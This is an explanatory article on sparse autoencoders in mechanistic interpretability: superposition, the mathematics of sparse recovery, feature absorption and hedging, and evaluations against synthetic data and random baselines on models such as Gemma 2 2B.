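# Sparse Features and Distributed Representations: What Feature-Level Explanations of Neural Networks Can Miss

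## Activations, superposition and sparse dictionaries

A feature-level explanation of a neural network describes the network's internal state as a short list of concepts. Partway through a news story about Cairo, the list might contain "Arabic place name" and "news report". Researchers produce these lists by training a second, small network to rewrite the first network's internal numbers as a sum of a few labelled directions. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network computes its outputs. It rests on the hypotheses that a concept corresponds to a direction and that a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, concludes that each hypothesis holds in some settings and fails in others. A feature-level explanation can therefore describe one part of a network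 correctly and misdescribe or miss another.

### Activations, neurons and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it holds a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. The list has a fixed length, so one can treat it as a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per number. Most current language models are transformers, in which every layer reads from and adds to a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer does this through attention, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector separately. At any depth, the residual stream is the token's starting vector plus everything the earlier attention and MLP parts have added.

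Inside the MLP, the network applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry separately. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. These entries are the neurons, and because the function treats each one separately, the axes of the space have a special status there. The axes of the residual stream have no special status, because one could rotate the whole stream, adjust the weights around it to match, and have the same model with different coordinates.

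Early work looked for single neurons that represent single concepts and found some, such as curve detectors in vision networks. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated concepts. One neuron in the vision network Inception v1 responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Some recent findings suggest that MLP neurons are easier to interpret than these examples imply, but most of the field looked for another unit of analysis.

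Psychologists and neuroscientists have long distinguished local coding, in which one neuron represents one concept, from distributed coding, in which a pattern across many neurons does. If the patterns for different concepts add together, each pattern is a direction in activation space. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues tested this on an image network in *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025). They added the network's activations for a picture of an elephant to its activations for a picture of a pink ball, and the sum was a good approximation of its activations for a picture containing both. The same held for photographs of a dog and a cat. Across ten further examples, the effect was statistically significant in the activations but absent in the raw pixels.

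The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that concepts correspond to directions. A concept vector is a direction that researchers take to stand for a concept. The dot product of an activation and a concept vector, calculated by multiplying matching entries and adding the results, measures how strongly the activation expresses the concept. Adding more of the vector to the activation strengthens the concept. The hypothesis covers all concepts in its strong form and only some in its weak form. The evidence that Barez and colleagues review supports the weak form, since some concepts lie along curves or surfaces, called manifolds, rather than along single directions.

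### Three concepts in a plane

A two-dimensional space has at most two perpendicular directions, but it can represent three concepts if their directions are not all perpendicular. For example, three concepts can be represented by vectors of length 1 at angles of 120 degrees: A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). Each axis is a neuron. Neuron 1 takes the value 1 for A and −0.5 for B and for C, and neuron 2 takes 0.87 for B and −0.87 for C, so each neuron responds to more than one concept. The table gives the dot product of the activation with each direction for several combinations of concepts.

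| Concepts present | Activation | Reading on A | Reading on B | Reading on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When one concept is present at strength 1, the readout is 1 along its own direction and −0.5 along each of the others. A ReLU removes this negative interference. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that this makes recovery exact for any single concept at any strength. When two concepts are present at strength 1, each has a readout of only 0.5. When all three are present at equal strength, their vectors cancel, so no method can distinguish that activation from one with no concepts present.

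Superposition means storing more concepts than there are dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Whether it is useful depends on how often the concepts occur together. Shi and colleagues work out the smallest case, in which two concepts share one dimension and point in opposite directions. If each is present independently with probability p, a ReLU readout fails only when both are present, which happens with probability p². When each concept occurs 1% of the time, the ReLU readout recovers about 99% of the variation in each. A linear readout recovers exactly half, however rare the concepts are.

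Training does find such arrangements. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) built a network that compresses a list of concept values x into a shorter vector h = Wx and then rebuilds the list as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). They gave it five concepts of unequal importance and two dimensions. When the concepts were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the concepts in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. A follow-up, *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), treats all concepts as equally important and finds that overlap is unnecessary until the stored concepts outnumber the dimensions. After that, there is a range in which the network overlaps some concepts and still drops others.

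Real models have far more dimensions than a plane. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a space with thousands of dimensions could hold a very large number of concepts with only slight interference between any two. This is a reason to think superposition is possible, but it remains a hypothesis in large language models, and Elhage and colleagues said they did not know how far their toy results carried over.

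A network can have polysemantic neurons without superposition, although people often take such neurons as proof of it. For example, a network might store two concepts along the perpendicular axes of two neurons. If both directions are rotated together by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both concepts. The directions are still perpendicular, so each concept can be read without interference from the other, and rotating them back restores one neuron per concept.

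Bricken and colleagues give another argument for the same result. Suppose a single on-off neuron helps predict the next token in four equally common, mutually exclusive contexts, each with its own correct continuation. If the neuron fires in only one context, the model predicts that continuation perfectly and guesses among the other three the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires in two contexts, the model always guesses between two continuations, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favors the polysemantic neuron, even though the contexts never occur together. They had tried to build models without superposition by forcing activations to be sparse, and gave up partly for this reason.

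### The sparse autoencoder

If polysemantic neurons come only from turned axes, the right rotation will give every concept its own axis, but no rotation can do this if a layer holds more concepts than dimensions. Describing such a layer takes a dictionary, which is a list with more directions than the space has dimensions. Many different sums of dictionary entries then give the same activation. In the plane above, A and B at strength 1 add up to (0.5, 0.87), and so do A and B at strength 2 together with C at strength 1. Sparse coding, a technique that neuroscientists applied to natural images in the 1990s, resolves the ambiguity by preferring the sum with the fewest terms.

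Researchers applied sparse coding to language long before the current work. Klindt and colleagues describe a 2015 study in which people tried to pick out the word that did not belong in a group. They succeeded 57% of the time when the groups came from ordinary word vectors and 71% of the time when the groups came from sparse-coded versions.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that does sparse coding cheaply enough for billions of activations. It has an encoder and a decoder. For an activation x, the encoder computes

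f = σ(Ex + b)

where E is a matrix, b is a vector of offsets, and σ is a function that sets most entries of the result to zero and leaves none negative. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as

x̂ = Df + c

Each entry of f, together with its column of D, is a feature. The column is the feature's decoder direction, the vector it adds to the reconstruction when active, scaled by the entry's value. When the feature is active depends on its row of E, which need not point the same way as the column. Many papers call these entries "latents" and reserve "feature" for whatever the network itself represents, because one would have to show that the two match. A "true feature" is a direction known to be present, in practice because an experimenter put it there.

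Bricken and colleagues used a single encoder step, partly because it scales more easily than slower iterative methods that solve the same problem better. They also worried that a stronger method might extract concepts that the model cannot recover from its own activations. The encoder, a linear step followed by a ReLU, resembles what an MLP layer can do.

Training adjusts the SAE to make the following loss small over a large body of text:

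‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty S on using many features, weighted by λ. Ideally S would count the active features, but small changes in their values don't change the count, so it provides no gradient for training. Early SAEs instead used the sum of the feature values, known as the L1 penalty, which penalises strength as well as number. If one feature with a decoder direction of length 1 should have strength a, the value that minimises (a − f)² + λf is a − λ/2, so the SAE underestimates the strength of every such feature, an effect called shrinkage. The SAE could also halve the L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving every feature value and doubling the length of every decoder direction. Fixing the directions at length 1 prevents this.

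Much of the later design work tries to choose the active features without distorting their strengths. The variants that appear most often are these:

- The ReLU SAE uses a ReLU for σ and the L1 penalty for S. It is the original recipe and now serves mainly as a baseline.
- The TopK SAE keeps the k largest values for each token and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty.
- The BatchTopK SAE, which Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, introduced, keeps the largest values across a whole batch of tokens, so that k is only an average. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the batch rule.
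- The JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each feature. Values below it become zero and values above it stay as they are. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, found a way to estimate the missing slope, which let them penalise the count of active features directly.
- The Matryoshka SAE trains nested dictionaries, in which the first few features must rebuild the activation on their own, then a larger group containing them, and so on.

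The nested design reduces a problem that sparsity causes. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs of several sizes on a small language model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 features, a single feature fired on female words and names, including "Lily". In one with 1,000, "Lily" had its own feature, and the general feature no longer fired on that name. This is called feature absorption, where a general feature fails to fire because a more specific one has taken over its direction. Absorption lets the SAE use one fewer active feature, but anyone reading the general feature would conclude that the model does not treat "Lily" as a female name. On Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, the nested design cut the rate of absorption on a first-letter test from 0.49 to 0.05 and lowered explained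 variance by two percentage points.

Two numbers describe how an SAE performs. L0 is the average number of features active on one token. Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction reproduces. The reconstruction error, x − x̂, is the part of each activation that it fails to reproduce. For a given dictionary size and training method, lowering L0 nearly always lowers explained variance. The number of active features can also vary widely around the average, and the BatchTopK SAE used one feature on some tokens and more than 80 on others. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares ReLU, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs with dictionaries of 16,384 and 65,536 features. It sets a target of 80 or 160 active features for all but the ReLU SAEs. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) treats BatchTopK and JumpReLU as the state of the art.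 Neither L0 nor explained variance measures whether the features mean anything, and Barez and colleagues report that better scores on these measures do not reliably lead to better results on the tasks people want SAEs for.

### What a feature-level explanation claims

To call something "the Arabic-script feature" is to make three claims at once:

1. The feature detects the concept. It is active when Arabic script is present and inactive otherwise.
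2. The model uses the feature. Later computation depends on what the feature contributes to the activation.
3. Changing the feature changes behaviour predictably. More of it makes the model produce Arabic script, and less of it makes the model worse at Arabic script and at little else.

Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. Researchers test detection by comparing the feature's activity with the text. Testing use requires an intervention, and the standard one is ablation. Researchers subtract the feature's contribution from the activation x, giving x − fᵢdᵢ, where fᵢ is the feature's value and dᵢ is its decoder direction. They then run the rest of the model and measure how the output changes. The measure can be the loss on the next token or the logits, which are the scores a model gives to candidate next tokens before they are converted to probabilities. Steering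 tests the last claim by adding a multiple of a direction to the activations, so that x becomes x + αdᵢ, in order to change what the model writes.

A neuron can detect a feature and still have little effect on the model's performance. Shi and colleagues describe neurons that respond to French text in two models of the same family. Removing one such neuron from the model with 70 million parameters raised its loss by 8%, while removing one from the model with 6.9 billion raised it by 0.2%. A label based on the activating text alone would have been the same in both models. Controlling a behaviour is also different from understanding how the model represents it. Researchers have found a direction that pushes a model towards or away from refusing requests, but Barez and colleagues observe that successful steering does not make that direction the only or complete way in which the model represents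 refusal. They also warn that a correctly identified mechanism need not give reliable control over the behaviour, because other parts of the model may compensate when someone disturbs it.

### The one-layer transformer of 2023

The programme took its present form in October 2023 with *Towards Monosemanticity*, from the AI company Anthropic, although another group had been working independently on the same idea. The experiment was tiny by today's standards. Bricken and colleagues trained a transformer with one layer and 512 MLP neurons, collected 8 billion activations from those neurons, and fitted ReLU SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features. Most of their analysis concerns a dictionary of 4,096 features.

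They tested their best-known example, a feature for Arabic script, against all three claims. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. That share rose from 25% where the feature was barely active to 98% at high values. The feature missed several instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a different feature fired in exactly those places. Ablating the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. When the group fixed the feature at its highest observed value and had the model continue a list of numbers from 1 to 10, the output changed as expected from the label. No single neuron matched the feature, and the closest responded to a mixture of non-English languages. A second transformer, trained from a different random start, yielded a feature whose activity correlated with that of the original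 feature at 0.91.

That is strong evidence for one feature, but the group had picked it because Unicode, the standard numbering of characters, makes Arabic script easy to define. To assess typical features, one author rated the interpretability of 162 features and neurons without knowing which was which. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, on a scale where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. To test coverage, the group replaced the MLP's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, and the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the MLP provides. A dictionary of 131,072 features kept 94.5%. Using a one-layer model also made the features' effects unusually easy to predict, because a feature acts on the logits almost linearly when there are no further layers to pass through. The group acknowledged that the results might not carry over to deeper models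 for that reason.

Dictionaries have since grown by several orders of magnitude. Google's Gemma Scope collection has more than 400 SAEs covering every layer of two of its models. OpenAI trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4, and Anthropic one with 34 million on Claude 3 Sonnet, of which roughly 12 million ever became active. The researchers chose these dictionary sizes. According to the Gemma Scope release, a dictionary with 30 million entries would not show that a model has 30 million features.

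## What mathematics says a sparse dictionary can recover

Choosing the sum with the fewest terms gives a unique description only if no other sum is as short. The classical results on when this holds cover the easier case, where the correct dictionary is known and only the active features have to be found. An SAE also has to learn the dictionary, and the wrong features can then give a lower training loss than the right ones.

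### When a sparse code is unique

Suppose an activation is a sum of k directions from a dictionary, each with its own strength. David Donoho and Michael Elad proved in 2003 that no other combination of k or fewer directions gives the same activation if

k < (1 + 1/μ)/2

Every direction here has length 1, and μ is the largest overlap between two different directions in the dictionary, measured by the absolute value of their dot product.

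The proof is by contradiction. If two such codes gave the same activation, their difference would be a combination of at most 2k directions that adds up to zero. The other directions, at most 2k − 1 of them, would have to cancel the one with the largest coefficient. Each can cancel at most a fraction μ of it, so (2k − 1)μ would have to be at least 1. But (2k − 1)μ is less than 1 for any k below the limit, so the second code cannot exist.

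Take a dictionary of 65,536 features for the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, which has 2,304 dimensions. The Welch bound, a standard result in coding theory, gives the smallest possible value of the largest overlap among N directions in d dimensions:

μ ≥ √((N − d) / (d(N − 1)))

Here that is 0.0205, which limits k to 24.9, so the guarantee covers at most 24 active features. SAEs of this size often use many more, and *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* sets targets of 80 and 160. The guarantee reaches 24 only if the directions are spread out as evenly as possible. If just two of them overlap by 0.5, it covers only one active feature.

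Recovery may still succeed above the limit, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary and allows for the worst possible pair of codes. The three directions A, B and C at 120 degrees overlap by 0.5, so the guarantee covers only one active concept. With two, the code is not always unique, since A and B at strength 1 give the same activation as C at strength −1. But an SAE's feature values cannot be negative, and with that restriction A plus B is the only sum of two or fewer directions that gives this activation.

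Typical codes are also easier to recover than the worst ones. Klindt and colleagues use a result from compressed sensing, the theory of rebuilding sparse signals from few measurements. If k of N features are active, recovery is very likely when the number of dimensions exceeds a constant times k log(N/k). If the constant were 1, then 2,304 dimensions would be enough for about 465 active features out of 65,536. This is only a rough guide because the true constant depends on the dictionary. The result also assumes that the dictionary is known. Even then, finding the sparsest code is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

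### What a single encoder step can miss

The amortisation gap is the accuracy an SAE loses by using a single encoder step instead of searching separately for the best code for each activation. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap is zero only if the encoder is expressive enough and trained well enough to return an optimal code for every activation.

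The example in the plane shows why a single encoding step is not enough. Suppose the encoder computes w·x + b for concept A and then applies a ReLU. It should return 1 when A is present, alone or with B or C. Adding B or C must therefore leave the output unchanged, so w·B and w·C are both zero. Since B and C point along different lines in the plane, w must be 0. The encoder then returns 1 for every activation, including B alone, where it should return 0.

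O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove the general version in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*. If there are more concepts than dimensions and two or more can be present together, no encoder with one linear step and a ReLU recovers every code, even where compressed sensing guarantees that recovery is possible. This is again a worst-case result. Earlier theorems show that a one-step encoder close to the right dictionary can recover most codes drawn from a suitable random distribution, and O'Neill and colleagues note that the two findings are compatible. The proof does not cover methods that refine their answer over several steps.

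To see whether the gap matters in a language model, O'Neill and colleagues trained three dictionaries of 16,896 features on layer 9 of GPT-2 Small. One used the usual SAE encoder, one used a two-layer encoder with an extra hidden layer, and one used an iterative search. The two-layer encoder had a slightly lower reconstruction error than the SAE (0.055 against 0.061) and fewer active features per token (31 against 36). They had GPT-4o describe 500 features from each dictionary and predict from the descriptions which text would activate them. The median score was 0.83 for the two-layer encoder and about 0.6 for the other two. The iterative search should have had the smallest gap, but they had not tuned it well. They could not explain why the two-layer encoder scored so much higher, so the result shows that a stronger encoder can produce features that are easier to describe, but not that those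 features are closer to the truth.

### Learning the dictionary from activations

A better encoder does not help if the dictionary is wrong. An SAE learns its dictionary from activations alone, and these do not always contain enough information to identify the true features. If two true features always occur together, only their sum appears in the data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that no method that only reconstructs activations can reliably separate such features without further assumptions.

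Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, study when an SAE finds the true features. In their model, each concept is present independently with the same probability, and the SAE uses the same weights for encoding and decoding. They prove that the true directions give an optimal SAE as the probability of each concept approaches zero. Almost every activation then contains at most one concept, and the ReLU removes the interference that a single concept causes.

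With more concepts present, an encoder that points along the true directions can give badly wrong values. One of their examples again uses three directions at 120 degrees. If the concepts have strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the encoder returns 0.3, 0 and 0. In another example, one concept has its own dimension, while two others point in opposite directions along a second dimension. For strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the encoder returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the weakest concept appears strongest.

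The theorem does not cover real dictionaries. It requires that no two concept directions have a positive dot product, and a space of d dimensions has room for at most 2d such directions, or 4,608 in Gemma 2 2B. The analysis also leaves out the sparsity penalty. This omission undermines a further theorem, that the true directions remain optimal at any sparsity if they form opposite pairs or polygons. An SAE with four features can rebuild every point in the plane exactly by using the positive and negative halves of two axes, while the triangle of true directions cannot. Cui and colleagues' conclusion that full recovery is impossible at realistic sparsity therefore rests more on their examples and synthetic tests than on the proofs.

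### How absorption lowers the loss

Absorption, as in the case of "Lily", comes from the sparsity penalty and can arise whenever one concept implies another. Let p be the direction of a parent concept, such as "starts with S", and c the direction of a child, such as the word "short". Both have length 1, they are perpendicular, and the child never occurs without the parent. Two dictionaries then rebuild every activation perfectly:

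| Concepts present | Activation | Faithful code | Absorbed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent only | p | 1 along p | 1 along p |
| Parent and child | p + c | 1 along p and 1 along c | 1.41 along (p + c)/1.41 |
| L1 cost with the child present | | 2 | 1.41 |
| L0 if 20% of parent tokens have the child | | 1.2 | 1.0 |

The absorbed code has one feature for the parent without the child and another for the two together. This code has a lower sparsity penalty, whether the penalty counts active features or adds up their values. A one-step encoder can also compute it. If the parent feature's encoder direction is p − c, its dot product with p is 1 and its dot product with p + c is 0, so the feature switches off whenever the child appears.

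*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) shows that a smooth path connects the faithful code to the absorbed one. Along this path, the parent's encoder direction is p − δc and the child's decoder direction is c + δp. As δ rises from 0 to 1, reconstruction stays perfect and the L1 penalty falls steadily. The paper lets the decoder directions change length, so the penalty on child tokens falls from 2 to 1. With lengths fixed at 1, it still falls steadily, from 2 to 1.41. Gradient descent can therefore reach the absorbed code by small steps that each lower the loss.

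Ablation then gives misleading results. On a token with the child, the parent feature's value is 0, so subtracting its contribution leaves the activation unchanged. A researcher who sees no change in the output might conclude that the model does not use the parent concept there, although p is still present at full strength. Ablating the child feature removes both p and c, which makes the child look more important than it is.

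This can happen without a strict hierarchy. Chanin and colleagues trained a small SAE on artificial data in which the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time. The parent feature only partly switched off, falling from 1.00 when the parent was alone to 0.67 when both were present, so someone reading the lower value would underestimate the parent concept's strength by a third.

### The first-letter tests

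Spelling is a natural test because the right answer is always clear and every word that starts with S has other properties too. Chanin and colleagues prompted Gemma 2 2B to name the first letters of words. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a classifier that uses labelled examples to learn to read a concept from the full activation. They looked for the matching features in the Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,000 and 65,000 features. No SAE did as well as the probes. In SAEs with few active features, the letter features tended to be right when they fired but missed many words. In those with many active features, they tended to catch more of the words but also fire on wrong ones.

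One feature in layer 3 appeared to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines false alarms and misses, and its maximum is 1). It did not fire on "short", although the probe classified that word correctly and the model could spell it. A separate feature for variants of "short" fired instead. That feature's decoder direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the main feature's, but the feature fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

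Ablating the "short" feature reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than ablating any other feature. When the group removed the probe's direction from the feature and repeated the test, the effect disappeared. This is good evidence that the model was using the letter information in the "short" feature, which someone reading its top examples would think represents only one word.

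Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including some they trained on two other small models. It was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. Their measure counts a case only if the letter features are completely inactive and a single other feature has a much larger effect than the rest, so it probably misses many cases. It also relies on thresholds they chose by inspection, and it stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, where attention has already moved the spelling information to another token.

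Gaps of this kind at least have a recognisable exception. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a related failure in which two features divide a concept with no meaningful boundary, for example by firing on different arbitrary sets of mathematical terms. Each feature seems to have a single meaning, so checking features one at a time does not reveal the problem.

### Narrow dictionaries and feature hedging

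Absorption gets worse with width, but a dictionary with too few features can lower its loss by mixing the parent and child in one feature. Suppose the parent is present on 25% of tokens, the child on a fifth of those, and the SAE has only one feature. If that feature points along the parent's direction p, it misses the child's direction c on 5% of tokens, and the average squared error is 0.05. If it tilts towards c until it contains about a quarter as much c as p, the error falls to 0.038, the lowest value that one direction can reach without offsets. The tilt adds a small error on tokens with only the parent, but reduces the larger error on tokens with both.

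Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trained SAEs on this case and found the same mixture of about a quarter in both the encoder and the decoder. They call this mixing feature hedging. A stronger L1 penalty did not remove it, because the mixed feature fires no more often than a pure one. When the two concepts were negatively correlated, the feature included a negative amount of the second. When they were independent, the feature stayed pure.

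Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so the group measured hedging indirectly. They added 64 features to a trained SAE, continued training, and compared the old decoder directions with those of a copy that had the same extra training but no new features. If an old feature had been hedging, adding a new one should remove the foreign component from its direction. They measured how far the old directions had moved along the new ones and subtracted the movement along random directions. On Gemma 2 2B, this measure fell steeply as the dictionaries grew from 128 to 65,536 features but never reached zero. Widening a dictionary reduces hedging but increases absorption.

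The nested dictionaries of Matryoshka SAEs discourage absorption. Suppose the smallest inner dictionary has a feature for the parent but none for the child. If the parent feature does not fire on "short", the inner reconstruction misses both p and c, for a squared error of 2. If it fires, the error is 1. Training therefore favours a parent feature that fires whenever the parent concept is present. When Bussmann and colleagues tested this on artificial data with a tree of concepts, a Matryoshka SAE recovered the true directions almost exactly, while a standard SAE absorbed the parents. The same training incentive explains the nine-tenths drop in absorption on Gemma 2 2B.

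But an inner dictionary with no feature for the child is the kind that hedges. In their hedging study, Chanin and colleagues found more hedging in Matryoshka SAEs. Changing how much each nested dictionary counts in the loss gave a better balance between hedging and absorption, but both remained. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting does not guarantee the same features from one training run to the next.

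### The price of single-meaning features

Both problems arise when a feature with more than one meaning improves a dictionary's score. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) generalize this in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*. They measure how far each feature's direction is from the nearest true concept and ask how low L0 and reconstruction error can be when that distance is limited. By definition, a stricter limit can never improve the best attainable result, because it only rules out some dictionaries. This alone doesn't show that a stricter limit makes the result worse.

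Their toy model puts a number on the cost. Concepts are perpendicular and either present or absent, and each feature stands for one concept or a sum of whole concepts. If every feature has a single meaning, then

L0 + average squared error = average number of concepts present

Leaving a concept out of the dictionary lowers L0 by the concept's frequency and raises the error by the same amount. In the absorption example, parent tokens contain 1.2 concepts on average, so any single-meaning dictionary has an L0 and error that add up to 1.2 on those tokens, whereas the absorbed code has an L0 of 1.0 and no error.

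The size of the saving depends on how often concepts occur together. If a dictionary has room for a "triangle" feature but none for "red", replacing "triangle" with "red triangle" lowers the error exactly when more than half of all triangles are red. Mencattini and colleagues stress that this condition concerns joint occurrence rather than correlation. If 60% of all shapes are red, the condition holds even when colour and shape are independent. It never holds for rare independent concepts, which is consistent with the pure feature that Chanin and colleagues found in the independent case.

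Mencattini and colleagues conclude that making features purer without worsening sparsity or reconstruction would require different training data. A change of architecture can still make features purer if some loss is acceptable. Matryoshka SAEs, for example, produce purer features but explain less of the variance.

They also used the theory to check nine scores from SAEBench, a public set of tests for SAEs. A valid measure of mixed meanings should generally improve as the limits on L0 and error loosen. None of the nine clearly did so on SAEs for Gemma. The score based on a language model's descriptions of features moved opposite to the predicted direction in 89% of comparisons between TopK SAEs, and the absorption score was close to chance. This evidence against the scores is weaker than it may seem, because the theorem describes the best possible dictionary at each setting, while the check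 compares individual trained dictionaries, which may fall short of the best by different amounts.

### From theorems to trained models

How much a proof reveals about a trained SAE depends on what the proof assumes. The amortisation result applies to any one-step ReLU encoder, however well trained, but it doesn't estimate how many real activations the encoder gets wrong. The absorption proof shows only that the loss falls along one particular path. The evidence that absorption occurs in SAEs trained on language models comes from the first-letter tests. The recovery guarantees require the true concepts to be rare, independent or nearly perpendicular, which nobody can check for a language model without already having the list of concepts.

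A good reconstruction also cannot show which dictionary is right. The faithful and absorbed codes reconstruct every activation identically, and training selects one of them because it has the lower sparsity penalty. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe this as a problem of identifiability, which concerns what the evidence can determine when several explanations fit it equally well. They argue that a feature can be easy to interpret without being unique or identifiable, and activation data alone do not determine what an intervention would do.

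More informative data can narrow the choice. Joshi and colleagues give the example of sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from pairs of texts that differ in a few concepts. They provably recover the concepts that vary between the texts, up to order and scale. But if sentiment and topic always change together in the pairs, the method cannot separate them.

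## Known answers, random baselines and repeated training

The proofs show that training can favour the wrong features, but not how often it does. Experimenters can measure this by building activations from features they chose and checking whether an SAE finds those features. On a real language model, researchers instead compare trained dictionaries with partly random ones, or train several dictionaries and see which features reappear.

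### Synthetic activations

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. Their SAEs had 3,200 features and a target L0 of 20, so both settings matched the data. For each of the original directions, they found the closest decoder direction.

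In the first version, every true feature was equally common. The BatchTopK SAE reached an explained variance of about 0.67, which would normally be considered reasonable. But only 3 of the 3,200 true features matched a decoder direction with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs also recovered almost none of the features, while the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them.

The TopK SAE found nearly all the features in the same data, so the data contained enough information to recover them, even though 20 active features is a lot for 100 dimensions. The uniqueness guarantee holds for at most five active features. The rough rule from compressed sensing, with a constant of 1, gives a minimum of 20 × ln(3,200/20) dimensions, or about 102, even when the dictionary is known. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's fixed number of active features for every activation leaves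 training less room to find other solutions.

Some concepts are more common than others in real text, so the second version varied the features' frequencies from about 1 in 300,000 activations to 1 in 16, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. All four SAEs had an explained variance of about 0.71, but TopK recovered 43% of the true features and the others 7 to 9%, almost all of them among the most frequent. Explained variance doesn't reveal the missing features because the most frequent 9% of features account for about 59% of all occurrences.

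These features occurred independently of each other, unlike real concepts. The group repeated the test on SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark with correlated features. With 100 active features, the average similarity between a true feature and its closest decoder direction was 0.83 for TopK and between 0.38 and 0.50 for the other three. All four explained at least 84% of the variance.

Artificial languages offer another kind of known answer, because the grammar determines what a model has to keep track of. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers on matched brackets, arithmetic expressions with the operators in front, and a simple fragment of English. The models generated valid strings more than 99% of the time. TopK SAEs trained on the first layer's output found clean features for grammatical properties.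 One was active exactly when the string needed one more expression to be complete, and another was active only on adjectives.

The group then fixed the first feature at zero, at its largest observed value, or at the negative of that value, and let the model finish the string. In the four examples they print, the strings needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more expressions, and the model wrote exactly that many under every setting. Changing the adjective feature had essentially no effect on the mix of parts of speech or on how many sentences were grammatical. Both features detect their concept, but there is no sign that the model uses them. It may get the count from other features, or recompute it from earlier tokens in the second layer. In a preliminary experiment, adding a loss term that rewards causal effects often produced features that changed the output.

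The results also depended heavily on the SAEs' settings. On the expression language, Menon and colleagues replaced the model's activations with reconstructions from TopK SAEs and counted how often the model still wrote valid strings. The average share of valid strings ranged from 0% to 99.9%, depending on what they normalised and whether they added a learned offset to the input. SAEs with an L1 penalty consistently failed to find interpretable features.

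### Dictionaries with random parts

For a language model, one can at least ask whether a trained dictionary does better than one that could not have learned the right features. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 features on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and compared them with three versions in which some part stays random:

- In the frozen decoder, the decoder directions keep their random starting values. Training can change when a feature fires but not what it adds to the reconstruction.
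- In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity to its random starting value must stay at or above 0.8.
- In the frozen encoder, the encoder directions stay random. Training sets only the thresholds for firing and the decoder.

The researchers scored all of them on standard tests. The interpretability score measures how well a language model's description of a feature predicts which text activates it. Probing picks the one feature that best separates, say, positive from negative reviews, then measures how accurately it classifies new ones. Guessing would score 0.5. For causal editing, the researchers copied feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French. The score averages how well the edit makes the intended change and how well it leaves everything else alone.

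The best baseline on each test scored close to the trained SAE, with 0.87 against the SAE's 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing.

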